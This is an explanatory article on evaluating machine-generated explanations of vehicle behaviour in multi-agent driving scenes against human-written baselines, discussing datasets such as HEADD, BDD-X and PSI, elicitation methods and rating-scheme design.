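# Evaluating explanations of agent behaviour in multi-agent scenes against human-written explanations

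## What is being evaluated, and against what

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to make the behaviour of automated systems understandable to people. Some of this work concerns agents, which are systems such as robots, game-playing programs and self-driving cars that choose one action after another. When several agents share a scene and react to one another, it is hard to work out why one of them acted as it did, and harder still to tell whether a proposed explanation is good. Researchers often show people recorded scenes and ask them to explain what they saw. Other people then rate those explanations, and the highest-rated ones become the standard for judging explanations written by a program. The best documented work of this kind concerns driving and comes from one group at the University of Edinburgh.

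The ego agent, or ego vehicle in traffic, is the agent whose behaviour needs explaining. An explainer is a person who writes an explanation of that behaviour. A rater is a person, or sometimes a language model, that judges an explanation someone else wrote.

### One lane change, four answers

Two lanes run in the same direction towards a T-junction, where a side road leaves to the right. A blue car, the ego vehicle, is in the right lane, and its destination is straight ahead, past the junction. Another car, faster at first, is ahead of it in the left lane. This other car cuts into the right lane in front of the blue car and begins to slow down for a right turn. The blue car moves to the left lane and drives on. Why did the blue car change lanes?

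*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht and colleagues, 2020) used this scene to test IGP2, a planner that chooses a vehicle's manoeuvres. Two later papers on generating explanations reused the scene. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CEMA, which explains an action by simulating other ways the scene could have gone. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) introduced AXIS, in which a language model queries a simulator before writing an explanation.

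People can answer the question correctly in quite different ways. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) sort answers into four explanatory modes according to how the explainer frames them. Their study, *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, produced the HEADD dataset of driving explanations written and rated by people.

| Explanatory mode | What the answer rests on | An answer for the lane change |
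|---|---|---|
| Teleological | A goal, purpose or intention | "To reach its destination sooner." |
| Mechanistic | What brought the action about | "Because the car ahead slowed down." |
| Counterfactual | How things would have gone had something been different | "If the other car had not cut in, the blue car would have stayed in its lane." |
| Descriptive | What was visible, in other words | "It moved from the right lane to the left and drove on." |

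A description is not strictly an explanation, but Gyevnar and colleagues keep it in the list because people often offer one when asked to explain. The names for these categories also vary between papers. Some authors call mechanistic explanations "causal", the HEADD questionnaires use "contrastive" for counterfactual, and the CEMA paper uses "associative" for descriptive.

All four answers in the table can be true together, and one sentence can combine several modes ("it moved left because the car ahead was braking and it wanted to keep its speed"). Mechanistic and counterfactual answers are especially closely related. On the counterfactual theory of causation, "C caused E" means roughly that E would not have happened without C. Someone who names the braking car as the cause therefore implies something about what the blue car would have done without it, while someone who gives a counterfactual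 answer states this explicitly.

Counterfactual answers come in two forms, and an evaluator who doesn't distinguish them will misread the scores. The answer in the table removes the cause (cutting in), and the effect disappears with it. An explainer could instead change the action: "If the blue car had stayed in its lane, it would have got stuck behind the other car." The bad consequence is a reason for the action, so this answer expresses a purpose even though it is phrased as a counterfactual. In the HEADD study, Gyevnar and colleagues asked their explainers for changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, which encourages answers of the first form, which give no purpose.

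Teleological answers raise a separate worry because they treat a car as something that wants things. Anyone who gives such an answer adopts what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he defines this as a strategy of predicting and explaining what a system does by attributing beliefs, desires and similar states to it, then working out what a rational agent with those states would do. Any system that people can predict and explain this way counts as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), stresses that Dennett decides what counts pragmatically, without asking whether the object really has beliefs.

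A rater has no reason to mark the explanation that the blue car "wanted to get past" as false merely because it attributes a desire to a machine. The stated goal may still be wrong. With IGP2, one can check it, because the planner takes a destination as input and includes the time needed to reach it among its rewards. For a neural network without any explicit goal, the same explanation might be only a useful summary of how the car tends to behave.

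### Why several agents make the question harder

An observer who knows a maze's layout and exit has most of what is needed to explain the movements of a robot alone in it, because the walls do not react to the robot. In traffic, each vehicle $i$ chooses its action at time $t$ with probability $p(a_t^i \mid o_{1:t}^i)$, where $o_{1:t}^i$ is everything it has observed up to then. Those observations include other vehicles, whose actions depended on what they had observed, including vehicle $i$. Part of the reason for a car's lane change therefore lies in the behaviour of other cars.

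Not every nearby car influences the ego vehicle. To test CEMA, Gyevnar and colleagues enlarged the lane-change scene to 20 vehicles. This gave 180 candidate features of the vehicles' motion, most of which had no influence on the ego vehicle. People who expect interaction can also find it where there is none. In one AXIS scene, the ego vehicle changes lanes only to reach its exit, and according to the experts' account, the other car "had no impact" on its decision.

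The other driver's goal is hidden as well, since an observer sees only that the car changes lanes and brakes. IGP2 assumes that drivers act rationally and computes $p(G^i \mid s_{1:t}^i)$, the probability of each possible goal $G^i$ of vehicle $i$ given its path so far. In this scene, a driver who meant to go straight on would have had no reason to leave the left lane, so the cut-in raises the probability of a right turn. The blue car's manoeuvre depends on this inference, which the planner makes before the turn takes place. An explainer who has watched the whole clip may know that the other car turned right, while the planner had only a probability when the blue car moved.

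Such inferences can be wrong. In one of the AXIS scenes, a car stops at a crossroads as if it were waiting to turn left. The ego vehicle starts its own turn, but the other car drives straight on and the two collide. A correct explanation of the ego vehicle's action has to include the mistaken expectation that the other car would turn left, and an explainer who reports only what happened will leave it out.

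Causes also change over time. In the lane-change scene, the other car is faster than the blue car when it cuts in and slower a moment later, and the explanation should include both facts. An average over the whole clip could hide this, because a feature that favours the lane change early and counts against it later may appear to have no effect. CEMA therefore divides each simulated run into time slices and looks for causes in each slice separately. Unlike several earlier methods for single agents, it does not use a fixed diagram of causes and effects. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that in a changing scene with many agents, such a diagram may grow too large to use and need frequent recomputing.

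Finally, parts of the scene may be out of view. In another AXIS scene, which looks much like an ordinary lane change, the car ahead moves right to avoid a parked vehicle that it hides from the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle follows. The planner infers that something is blocking the lane because the other driver's move would make no sense on an empty road. In such cases, hidden goals and hidden objects have to be inferred together because each is evidence about the other. *Goal and Occluded Factor Inference*, a planning method described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022), does this with a joint probability over both. Hidden objects also complicate evaluation, because a viewer looking down on the road may see the parked vehicle and explain the action by something the ego vehicle could not observe.

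### What "good" can mean

Gyevnár and colleagues state the task behind AXIS as an optimisation problem. Let $h$ be a procedure that turns a recorded sequence of states $s_{1:n}$, covering all the agents, into an explanation. Slightly simplified, the best procedure is

$$\hat{h} \in \arg\max_h \; \mathbb{E}\left[R_h(s_{1:n})\right],$$

where $R_h$ is the reward that an outside judge gives to the explanations $h$ produces. The mathematics leaves $R_h$ entirely open, and this is where the difficulty of evaluation sits. A judge may reward an explanation because raters like it, because it is true, or because it helps someone predict what the agent will do or decide how to respond. What raters report is perceived quality, and it can part company with truth and with usefulness.

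Suppose an explainer writes, "The blue car changed lanes to avoid a collision with the car that had cut in." The explanation is fluent, and most drivers would probably accept it. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, gave much the same answer when the CEMA team described the scene to it in words, and the team counted it as correct. But when the team ran CEMA on the scene with 100 simulated alternatives, time to reach the destination was the reward component that differed most between runs with and without the lane change. Safety may have played some part, but it explains this planner's choice of the left lane less well than the answer suggests, and a rater who sees only the clip cannot tell.

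When pressed for other reasons, the model suggested an obstruction in the right lane, a planned left turn and a personal preference for the left lane, among others. Gyevnar and colleagues call these reasons correct and plausible. They are plausible, but the first two don't match the scene as described, which contains no obstruction and has the blue car going straight on.

An explanation can also be true but unsatisfying. IGP2 compares the simulated results of its options and picks the best, so when it moves into the left lane, it is true that "the planner's estimated value for a left lane change was higher than for staying in lane". Few passengers would be satisfied with this explanation, and it is nearly useless to them because the same kind of statement is true of every manoeuvre the planner makes.

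An explanation can be true but unhelpful. "It changed lanes because of the other car" is correct, but a passenger couldn't use it to predict whether the blue car will turn at the junction or drive past it. The teleological answer is more helpful if it includes the destination. A false explanation can also be useful for a while. Somebody who believes that the blue car always overtakes anything braking in front of it will correctly predict this lane change and many others, but will be wrong when overtaking would make its trip longer.

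So a score for one quality of an explanation is not evidence of another quality unless someone has tested whether the two are related. The HEADD study measured what raters liked, and Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether the same explanations help anyone predict what the vehicle will do. The AXIS evaluation gives separate scores for preference, correctness and the prediction of goals and next actions.

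### Baseline, reference and actual cause

A human baseline is a set of human-written explanations to compare with the machine-written ones, usually by having the same raters score both. If the machine-written explanations score as highly as the baseline, raters like them about as much as explanations written by people. This doesn't show that the machine-written explanations are true, because the people who wrote the baseline may have been wrong.

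A reference explanation is an expert's account of the scene, which the evaluator treats as correct. In the AXIS reference for the lane change, the blue car overtakes because it infers that the other car wants to turn right and would slow it down. The evaluator marks an answer correct if it agrees with this account and incorrect if it contradicts it, regardless of whether readers like the answer.

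References deserve more suspicion than they usually get. The prompt for the AXIS judge labels the reference "ground truth", but it is a short text written by people, who can make mistakes. In one scene, the ego vehicle moves to the right lane to take a right exit, but according to the reference it "changed lanes left because it had to turn right". Experts can also weigh the same reasons differently. Elsewhere in the AXIS appendix, the scene description lists safety among the benefits of the blue car's lane change, while the reference gives only the delay. The experts may also be too close to the system. The CEMA team checked their method against explanations from the designers of IGP2, who know that planner better than anyone but are not independent of it. Some of them also worked on CEMA.

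The actual cause of an action is whatever in the process that produced it led to that action rather than another. For a planner like IGP2, part of this process can be inspected. Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022), had the planner record how it reached each decision and built their explanations from that record. Someone who watches the blue car change lanes has no such record. They see the road, the other car and the movement, and interpret these using what they know about driving. Their explanation of the visible behaviour can be entirely reasonable even if the computation behind it depended on different factors.

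Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the HEADD study, where participants were not explaining the logic by which a vehicle decides. They add that explaining a modern deep learning system in terms of its internal mathematics is arguably impossible. If they are right, nobody can determine the actual cause of some systems' behaviour, and the evaluator has to settle for a reference or for experiments in a simulator. An observer's account would still not be a report of the computation.

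Explanations from ordinary people became the benchmark partly because nothing else was available. When Gyevnar and colleagues planned CEMA's user study, they knew of no public, reproducible explanation method for driving that would have allowed a meaningful comparison. They tried GPT-3.5 but abandoned it because its answers changed between attempts and it found the right causes in only two of their four scenes. A year later, the AXIS team still knew of no comparable method and compared theirs with language models working without the simulator.

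The other reason for using lay explanations was that CEMA is for passengers, who need explanations that are short and easy to follow. More complex expert explanations were expected to serve them less well. Lay explanations are therefore a sensible standard for clarity, but not an especially authoritative one for causes, because the people who wrote them had watched an animated clip of 5 to 15 seconds and had no access to a planner.

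## Collecting explanations from people

People's explanations depend on what researchers show them and what they ask. Two teams could collect different explanations of the same lane change without either making a mistake, and a system's explanations might score well against one set and poorly against the other. Anyone who uses a human baseline therefore needs to know which scenes the team chose, who explained them and when, what the explainers knew, and exactly what the team asked.

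### Choosing the scenes

Gyevnar and colleagues designed the 14 HEADD scenes themselves, drawing on earlier research on driving and explanation. They animated each scene from above, with the ego vehicle in blue. To cover safety, time efficiency and comfort, they graded each scene on all three according to the kind of explanation they meant it to prompt.

| HEADD scene | Efficiency | Comfort | Safety |
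|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Overtaking a slow car that is probably looking for a parking space | High | Low | Low |
| 6. Overtaking a car that slows down before a T-junction | High | Low | Medium |
| 11. Braking hard when a ball rolls out from behind a truck | Low | Medium | High |
| 13. Slowing down for a sharp bend | Medium | High | Low |
| 14. Braking rapidly to merge behind a truck on a highway | Low | High | Medium |

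Seven of the 14 scenes have a high grade for safety, five for efficiency and only three for comfort, so an average over the whole set gives the most weight to safety. The grades reflect the designers' intentions, so someone reusing the set should check the answers to see whether people wrote about comfort in the comfort scenes. Scene 13 seems a weak test of explaining interaction, since its summary mentions no other road user.

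Invented scenes are useful because the designer knows the ego vehicle's destination and can rebuild the scene with one car missing. Gyevnar and colleagues also wanted scenes rich enough to be interesting but simple enough that an onlooker could plausibly work out the reason for the action. However, a hand-picked set doesn't show how often such situations arise on the road.

Recorded traffic has the opposite problem, because much of it needs little explanation. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built BDD-X, an early dataset of driving explanations, from 6,984 dashcam videos of about 40 seconds each. Annotators described and justified more than 26,000 actions, and the most common words in their reasons were "traffic", "light" and "red". *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) describes a dataset on when people need an explanation, which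 uses clips from a smaller collection of braking events. The researchers did not use BDD-X because a large portion of it showed ordinary driving with no moment worth explaining. They also noticed that people agreed more readily about the need for an explanation when a scene came close to a crash. A machine could easily match a baseline full of red lights, so a match would be little evidence that it explains behaviour well.

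Researchers can use real scenes and still filter out the dull ones. *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from a study that had recorded 110 people's own cars for a year, over 1.4 million miles. The recordings contained more than 70,000 encounters with pedestrians. Annotators identified over 3,000 potential conflicts, in which the car and the pedestrian would have collided if, from some moment on, both had kept their speed and direction. The PSI dataset contains 196 of these, chosen at random, each 15 seconds long. Another team could apply the same rule to its own recordings, whereas a designer's sense of what is interesting would be hard to reproduce.

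Researchers could also let passengers choose which moments need explaining. *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) recorded when passengers in automated vehicles wanted an explanation, together with sensor data about the surroundings, the driving and the passengers themselves. Physiological data were among the key predictors of when passengers wanted one. This finding concerns timing and doesn't settle what a good explanation should contain, but it suggests a weakness of animated clips. Viewers don't feel the car brake, and may not wonder about the things a passenger would.

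### Who explains, and at what moment

Gyevnar and colleagues recruited their 54 explainers through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. All were in the United States and had English as their first language. Their ages ran from 19 to 73, with a median of 36; 48 held a driving licence and 49 had some tertiary education. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that this sample could introduce a cultural bias, and that people might favour other explanatory modes in less familiar domains such as warehouse management.

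Each of the 54 explainers saw seven of the 14 scenes, which works out at 27 people per scene. That gives a good spread of wording for each scene, but 54 people are not many for generalising about explainers.

These people were onlookers who wrote after the action was over. So were the BDD-X annotators, whom Kim and colleagues recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowd-work platform. They chose workers who knew US driving rules and told them to imagine being a driving instructor and write what the driver was doing and why. The workers could pause and rewind the video. The instructor role probably helped them notice relevant details, but it may also have encouraged them to justify a manoeuvre by citing a rule that supports it, whether or not the driver had that rule in mind. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit by calling the texts post-hoc rationalisations, since none of them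 came from the drivers.

They hoped that agreement between workers would make up for some of this, and had two people annotate each of 998 videos. They compared the wording with CIDEr, which scores shared phrases and gives more weight to distinctive ones. When two workers had described the action identically, their reasons scored 200.72. When one of the reasons came from a different video with the same action, the score was 136.72. So knowing only the action, such as that the car had stopped, was enough to produce about two thirds of the agreement. The workers were responding to the particular scene, but they also drew on common reasons why cars stop.

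An alternative is to ask the driver. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) recorded a driving instructor who spoke his thoughts aloud as he drove around London, and analysed three one-hour videos. He usually announced what he had noticed, then what he planned to do, and left general remarks for when the car was moving steadily again. For each observation, he named the kind of road user, what it was doing and where it was. This order is useful because the reason often comes before the action, when the speaker can't yet know how things will turn out, although he sometimes announced a plan during or after carrying it out.

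He also made counterfactual comments. For instance, he explained why he stayed behind a bus by describing where he would have ended up had he tried to go around it. But he is only one driver, with advanced training and practice in this sort of commentary, so it is unclear whether his habit of observing first and planning second reflects how drivers think or how instructors learn to talk.

*NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) is a much larger collection of drivers' explanations. Thirty experienced drivers and five licensed instructors followed a fixed 14.5-kilometre route in Brisbane. Of the 2,050 events, drivers commented on 804 unprompted and on 385 when a researcher in the front seat asked after the manoeuvre. An engineer in the back postponed the other 861 because talking would have been unsafe or impractical. After the drive, each driver watched 15-second clips of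 their postponed events, and of any events whose first explanation the engineer had found insufficient, and answered up to four questions about each: what they did, why, what they perceived, and what could have happened otherwise.

Explanations given after the drive were longer, with a median of 19 words against 13. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues attribute this to reflection, which is plausible, but the questions and the events also differed. Drivers could be asked four questions after the drive, while some of their remarks in the car were unprompted. Only 13% of the events whose explanations were postponed also have an explanation from inside the car. Drivers explained just 333 events at both times, mostly because their first explanation was inadequate. Measuring the effect of timing would require randomly assigning events to be explained immediately or later.

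Drivers' explanations of their own actions are most useful for showing what drivers notice and mention. Drivers know what they meant to do and onlookers don't, but this is of limited help in evaluating an automated vehicle, because a human driver's reasons for changing lanes are not evidence of why a planner did so.

Jing and colleagues limited annotators' hindsight using video, without needing anyone to ride in a car. The video stops at the first frame in which a pedestrian is visible, and the annotator estimates whether that person intends to cross in front of the car, choosing "cross", "not cross" or "not sure". The annotator then moves forward frame by frame, marks each point where the estimate changes, and writes down why. In a separate pass through the same video, annotators mark how they would drive, such as speeding up or slowing down, and again give reasons.

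Annotators do not know how the scene ends when they give these reasons on the first pass, but they do on the second. They first explain a pedestrian's intention, and then how they imagine they would drive themselves. They do not explain why the recorded driver braked.

Between 9 and 24 of the 74 annotators judged each scene, so the design shows how much onlookers can disagree. In over 58% of the scenes, on average fewer than 20% of annotators departed from the most popular answer. But in more than 30% of the scenes, there was at least one moment when no answer had the support of half the annotators. A team that collects only one explanation per scene can't tell which scenes divide people in this way.

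Outside driving, some researchers have used explanations that people were already giving. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) studied live commentary on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies and fight on a map that each sees only in part. The study used one randomly chosen game from each of ten top-level tournament matches, with 16 commentators in total, working in pairs. Nobody prompted the commentators, who were professionals at explaining a fast game to an audience whose questions they had to guess.

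Natural speech has to be filtered for explanations. Commentators are also there to entertain and fill quiet moments with jokes, so Dodge and colleagues first had to separate remarks that explained the game from remarks that didn't. They then analysed 1,024 explanations. Commentators talk about what interests them, so an evaluator who wants an explanation of a particular move may find that nobody mentioned it.

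The commentators' screen matters more. It showed them the whole map, while each player saw only part of it. They kept switching to views that revealed what a player could see, evidently because they thought they needed this to explain the player's choices. A person explaining a HEADD scene is in a similar position, looking down on a junction, but can't switch to the blue car's view.

### What explainers know and what researchers ask

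Gyevnar and colleagues told each explainer the blue car's destination. This makes purposive answers easier to write and less speculative, but HEADD therefore does not show how well people infer a goal from movement alone. Anyone who compares a machine with these explanations also has to account for what the machine knows. The people had an advantage over a machine that has to infer the destination, but were at a disadvantage to one that can read the planner's rewards.

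Half the explainers saw the blue vehicle described throughout as a "self-driving car", and the other half saw it described as a "car". All of them answered four questions about each scene, in any order they chose, and could rewatch the clip.

| Intended mode | What the HEADD prompt told people to do |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | Describe what the blue car did |
| Teleological | Explain why the car, given its goal, chose what it did "over different actions" |
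| Mechanistic | Explain how the car "was influenced" to act as it did |
| Counterfactual | Describe how the scene could be altered to make the car behave differently |

A note under the counterfactual prompt told people that the new actions didn't have to be the best ones available.

People tend to repeat the wording of prompts like these in their answers. In one scene, the blue car turns right and stops for pedestrians at a crossing. One reply to the mechanistic prompt was "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing", which repeats the prompt's verb. Few people would say this to a passenger. Raters who read a dozen such answers may also start to recognise which prompt produced each one, and if machine-written explanations are included, they will stand out because they lack the phrase.

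The phrase "over different actions" complicates the teleological prompt by inviting people to compare alternatives as well as state a goal. People also did not always follow the counterfactual prompt. Gyevnar and colleagues print three sample answers for the crossing scene. One changes the scene by removing the pedestrians, but the other two change what the car does, as in "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking", and so give a reason for stopping.

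Having one person answer all four questions requires fewer participants and keeps differences between writers from being mistaken for differences between modes. But the answers may depend on one another. For example, someone who has just named the pedestrians as the influence may look for something different to write in the next answer. Gyevnar and colleagues checked for order effects using length and sentence complexity as stand-ins for effort, but those measures would miss this kind of dependence. Giving each person only one prompt per scene would avoid the problem, but it would take about four times as many people to collect the same number of answers.

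Kim and colleagues gave BDD-X annotators one box for what the car was doing and another for why, after finding in early trials that separate boxes helped people understand the task. This separates description from justification, but annotators could still give any kind of reason in the second box. One wrote that a car pulled over "to avoid a large pothole on the right", which is a purpose, and another wrote that a car slowed because it was entering a school crossing zone, which is a mechanistic reason.

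For PSI, each time annotators changed their estimate of a pedestrian's intention, they answered separate questions about the pedestrian, other road users, goals, the road and social norms. Their reasons averaged about 250 characters. Such questions bring out considerations that people would otherwise leave unsaid, but they may also elicit reasons that played no part in the judgement, since a person who has to comment on social norms will usually think of a norm to mention.

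### How loosely a prompt controls the answer

In HEADD, answers to the teleological prompt contained more about goals and intentions than answers to the other prompts, and were less likely to mention the actions of other road users. The prompt made no detectable difference to mentions of the road layout or traffic laws.

Of the 986 non-descriptive explanations in HEADD, 719 (73%) nonetheless showed at least two modes. One answer, for example, says "It stopped for the pedestrians to cross" and also mentions the car seeing the crossing. The count is based on judgements by people who later rated the explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues treated a mode as present if its average score was at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and used the raters' majority vote to decide whether an explanation was counterfactual.

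The 73% figure depends on these choices, and a stricter cut-off would lower it. Mechanistic content also had two scales, one for other road users and one for the road and its laws. If the two were counted separately, an answer about a braking car and a junction would be classed as mixed even though it was entirely mechanistic. The broad finding would probably still hold under a different count.

People also mentioned purposes in answers that were meant only to describe. Gyevnar and colleagues searched the 361 descriptive answers for phrases they classed as purposive, such as "to let", "in order to" and "need to", and found them in 138 (38%). By far the most common was "wait to" in its various forms, with 78 occurrences, though whether it should count is debatable. "The car waited for the pedestrians to cross" attributes a purpose, but it is about the shortest way to report what everyone could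 see. The search would also miss purposes expressed in other words, so the 38% is only a rough indication that people don't readily describe traffic without mentioning intentions.

The prompt is therefore a poor label for an explanation. A team comparing a machine's teleological explanations with human ones should select the human ones by their content and report the prompt separately, as part of the collection method. The team could require people to write in a single mode, but Gyevnar and colleagues argue that explanations with cleanly separated modes would be less like the ones people really give.

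### Cleaning the answers

Gyevnar and colleagues collected 1,447 responses and kept 1,347. They rejected five people who failed at least one of two attention checks, removed useless answers such as "I don't know" or "None" by hand, and ran a spelling checker over the rest.

Counterfactual answers were lost most often. Each scene was assigned to 27 people on average, and about 25.8 descriptive, 25.0 teleological, 24.2 mechanistic and 21.2 counterfactual answers per scene remained. Roughly a fifth of the possible counterfactual answers are therefore missing, compared with about one in twenty of the descriptive ones. Scenes 13 and 14 were particularly difficult because some people couldn't think of a change that would make the blue car behave differently. This is understandable for a car slowing down before a sharp bend, since the obvious change is to straighten the road.

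Removing the answer "Nothing I can think of" is sensible if the aim is a set of explanations for people to rate, but it discards evidence that an attentive person watched the clip and saw no alternative. The remaining counterfactuals over-represent scenes where an alternative is easy to imagine and people who are good at imagining one. A machine will normally produce a counterfactual for every scene on request, so a fair comparison should either include the cases where people could not think of one or report results for scenes 13 and 14 separately.

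Correcting spelling keeps raters from marking down a good explanation for a typing error, and it removes an easy clue to which texts people wrote. But it also makes the human set tidier than what people produce. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues did something similar with speech, removing filler words from their transcripts. Correcting the text and leaving it as written are both defensible if the team keeps the original and treats the human-written and generated explanations the same way.

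### When the explainer uses a chatbot

Crowd workers who are asked to type explanations can now finish sooner by having a chatbot write them. BDD-X dates from 2018, before chatbots could write such answers, so its baseline doesn't have this problem. For a dataset collected today, the usual screening offers little protection. The measures that Gyevnar and colleagues describe target inattention and empty answers, so they would not catch a worker who watches the clip carefully, passes both attention checks and then has a chatbot write the explanation. This is not evidence that anyone did so for HEADD.

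Reading the answers by hand helps even less, because it removes those that are nearly empty or admit to having no idea. These are the most likely to be human, since chatbots seldom give them. If an evaluator repeats the HEADD study and every worker gives a full, grammatical counterfactual for the sharp bend in scene 13, the evaluator has reason to suspect that some of them used chatbots.

Showing workers a video doesn't stop them from using chatbots either. Jing and colleagues gave several multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, still frames from PSI videos and the same instructions as the human annotators. The models returned estimates with reasons, and a worker could get the same from a chatbot by giving it a few screenshots. The models' answers were wordy and included irrelevant details, such as a pedestrian "holding coffee", and all the models had trouble telling which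 way the pedestrian was moving. These faults could have exposed a careless worker in 2025, but they are a weak basis for screening now because models have improved and a worker who has seen the clip can quickly correct the direction.

The damage to a comparison is easy to work out in a simple case. Let $h$ be the average rating of explanations that people really wrote and $m$ the average for the system under test. Suppose that a share $q$ of the supposed human baseline came from chatbots, and that raters score this text about as highly as the system's. The gap that the evaluator observes is then

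$$m - \left[(1-q)\,h + q\,m\right] = (1-q)(m-h).$$

If $q$ were 0.3, a true difference of half a point would be measured as 0.35 points. The machine would seem closer to human quality than it is, whether it is better or worse.

Choosing only the highest-rated explanations for the human baseline can greatly increase the share that is machine-written. For example, a team might collect 100 explanations, 10 of them machine-written, and keep the 10 with the highest ratings. If raters' liking for polished text puts five machine-written explanations in that group, the machine-written share rises from 10% to 50%.

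A team can explicitly forbid workers to use chatbots, block pasting into the answer box, and record typing. It can also ask workers at the end whether they had help, and promise to pay them either way. A worker can still retype an answer from a second screen, so typing records catch only the least determined. Software for detecting machine-written text needs particular caution, because a HEADD counterfactual averages about 25 words, which is very little to judge by. Before relying on such a tool, an evaluator should find out how often it labels human-written answers of that length as machine-written.

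The strongest protection against chatbot-written explanations is to collect at least part of the baseline in person or by live speech. For example, a driver explaining a lane change to a researcher in the next seat can't consult a chatbot. Supervised explanations cost far more than online ones, but even a few dozen for the same scenes would let the evaluator check the online answers against them. If the two sets differ noticeably in length, wording or how often people give up, the online set needs further checking before it is used as a baseline.

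### What to record

A team that publishes a human baseline should state the following.

- Where the scenes came from, the rule for choosing them, their length and viewpoint, and which of them involve real interaction between agents.
- How many people explained them, before and after exclusions, with their country, language, experience and pay.
- Whether people explained during the action, at a paused frame or afterwards, and whether they already knew the outcome.
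- What they knew about the ego agent, including its goal and anything hidden from it, and whether the machine had the same information.
- The exact wording and order of the questions, and how many answers each person gave per scene.
- The number of answers for each scene and prompt before and after cleaning, the reason for each removal, and the original text.
- What the team told explainers about using chatbots, how it checked, and how many answers it rejected as a result.

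## Designing the rating scheme

After collecting explanations, a team has to design the annotation scheme, which is the list of questions and scales that raters apply to each explanation. Some questions are about content: which causes an explanation mentions, how many there are, and whether it gives a purpose. Others are about quality, such as whether the explanation is satisfying, complete, detailed enough, or helpful for deciding when to trust the car.

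Scores are hard to learn from when one scale mixes an explanation's content with its quality. Two careful raters should agree that "It stopped for the people crossing" mentions other road users and leaves out traffic law, but they can reasonably disagree about whether it is satisfying, since one may also want to know why the car slowed down before the corner. If a team tells raters that a good explanation names several causes, for instance, explanations with several causes will score well because of that instruction.

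### HEADD's raters and their eleven questions

For the second HEADD study, Gyevnar and colleagues recruited 382 people who had not written any of the explanations. Like the explainers, they came from the United States and spoke English as their first language. Their median age was 38, and 343 of them held a driving licence.

Raters first took a lesson that used a simple driving scene to introduce causation and the explanatory modes, which it called "explanation targets" to avoid jargon. They then answered three single-choice questions, with two tries at each. Gyevnar and colleagues report rejecting people who "could not answer any of the three questions correctly". This could mean people who got all three wrong or people who got at least one wrong. If each question had four options, somebody guessing at random would get each one right half the time within two tries, and so would pass seven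 times in eight under the first reading but one time in eight under the second. Anyone who copies the design should state how many correct answers a rater needs to pass.

Each rater then watched the clip of one randomly chosen scene and judged 13 explanations of it, a number Gyevnar and colleagues chose after pilot studies. They left out answers to the descriptive prompt because they had not asked for causes there. They discarded data from 26 people who failed at least one of three attention checks. The median session took about 22 minutes.

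Raters answered two questions before reading any explanations, and then nine about each explanation.

| Kind | What raters judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Need | How much an explanation would help them understand the causes of the car's actions | 1 to 5 |
| Need | Why they would ask for one, from five possible reasons | Any number of reasons |
| Content | How much it targets the blue car's "goal(s), desire(s), or intention(s)" | 1 to 5 |
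| Content | How much it targets "the actions of the other traffic participants" | 1 to 5 |
| Content | How much it targets "the road layout or traffic laws" | 1 to 5 |
| Content | How many causes of the car's actions it mentions | Whole number |
| Content | Whether it is contrastive (counterfactual) | Yes or no |
| Quality | Whether it "has sufficient detail" | 1 to 5 |
| Quality | Whether it "is satisfying" | 1 to 5 |
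| Quality | Whether it "seems complete" | 1 to 5 |
| Quality | Whether it "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the self-driving car" | 1 to 5 |

The explainers knew the blue car's destination, but the raters did not. A rater could therefore judge whether an explanation mentioned a goal, but could only guess whether the goal was correct. A high score for teleological content means that the explanation describes a purpose, whether or not that purpose is correct.

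The content questions also have a gap that matters in scenes with several agents, because the question about goals covers only the blue car. In the lane-change scene, a good explanation might mention that the other car meant to turn right, and the closest place to record this is the question about other road users' actions. A rater who follows the wording strictly would give "The other car wanted to turn" a low score there, because wanting isn't an action. Adding one question about other agents' goals would fix this.

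Causes can be hard to count. For example, "It stopped because people were crossing and the law requires it" contains one cause or two, depending on whether the rater treats the law as a separate cause or as the reason the first cause has its effect. The teaching phase is the right place to settle such cases with worked examples.

A high score on the trust question means that the explanation gave the rater a better idea of when to trust the car, not that the rater trusts it. The label "Trust" in a results table makes this easy to misread. For example, a rater who learns from an explanation that the car misjudges pedestrians has a much better idea of when not to trust it, and should give a high score. In the CEMA user study, Gyevnar and colleagues used the same name for a different measure, based on nine statements about self-driving cars in general, such as whether they are reliable. The two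 sets of scores are therefore not comparable.

All four quality questions refer to a "self-driving car". Half of the explainers had read only about a "car", but the raters of their explanations believed a machine was driving. HEADD can therefore show whether people write differently about human and automated drivers, but not whether raters would accept an explanation more readily if they thought a person was driving.

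A more serious problem for later analysis is that the same person judged both content and quality. Suppose a rater likes an explanation and therefore credits it with saying a lot about goals. Content and quality ratings will then correlate even if goals had nothing to do with why the rater liked it. Any finding about which content predicts quality has this weakness. Having one group rate content and another rate quality would avoid the problem, but requires recruiting more people. The second group could also skip the lesson about causation, which may well make raters favour explanations that sound causal.

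Gyevnar and colleagues report 5,222 annotations of 986 explanations, where an annotation is one rater's set of answers about one explanation. Each explanation had between five and seven raters, 5.3 on average. However, 382 raters with 13 explanations each would produce only 4,966 annotations, and Gyevnar and colleagues don't explain the other 256. Cheng Wang, a co-author of the CEMA paper, lists HEADD on his web page *repositories & dataset* with 947 annotated explanations and five annotations for each. Gyevnar and colleagues published the data in more than one version, so anyone reusing it should name the version and count the rows.

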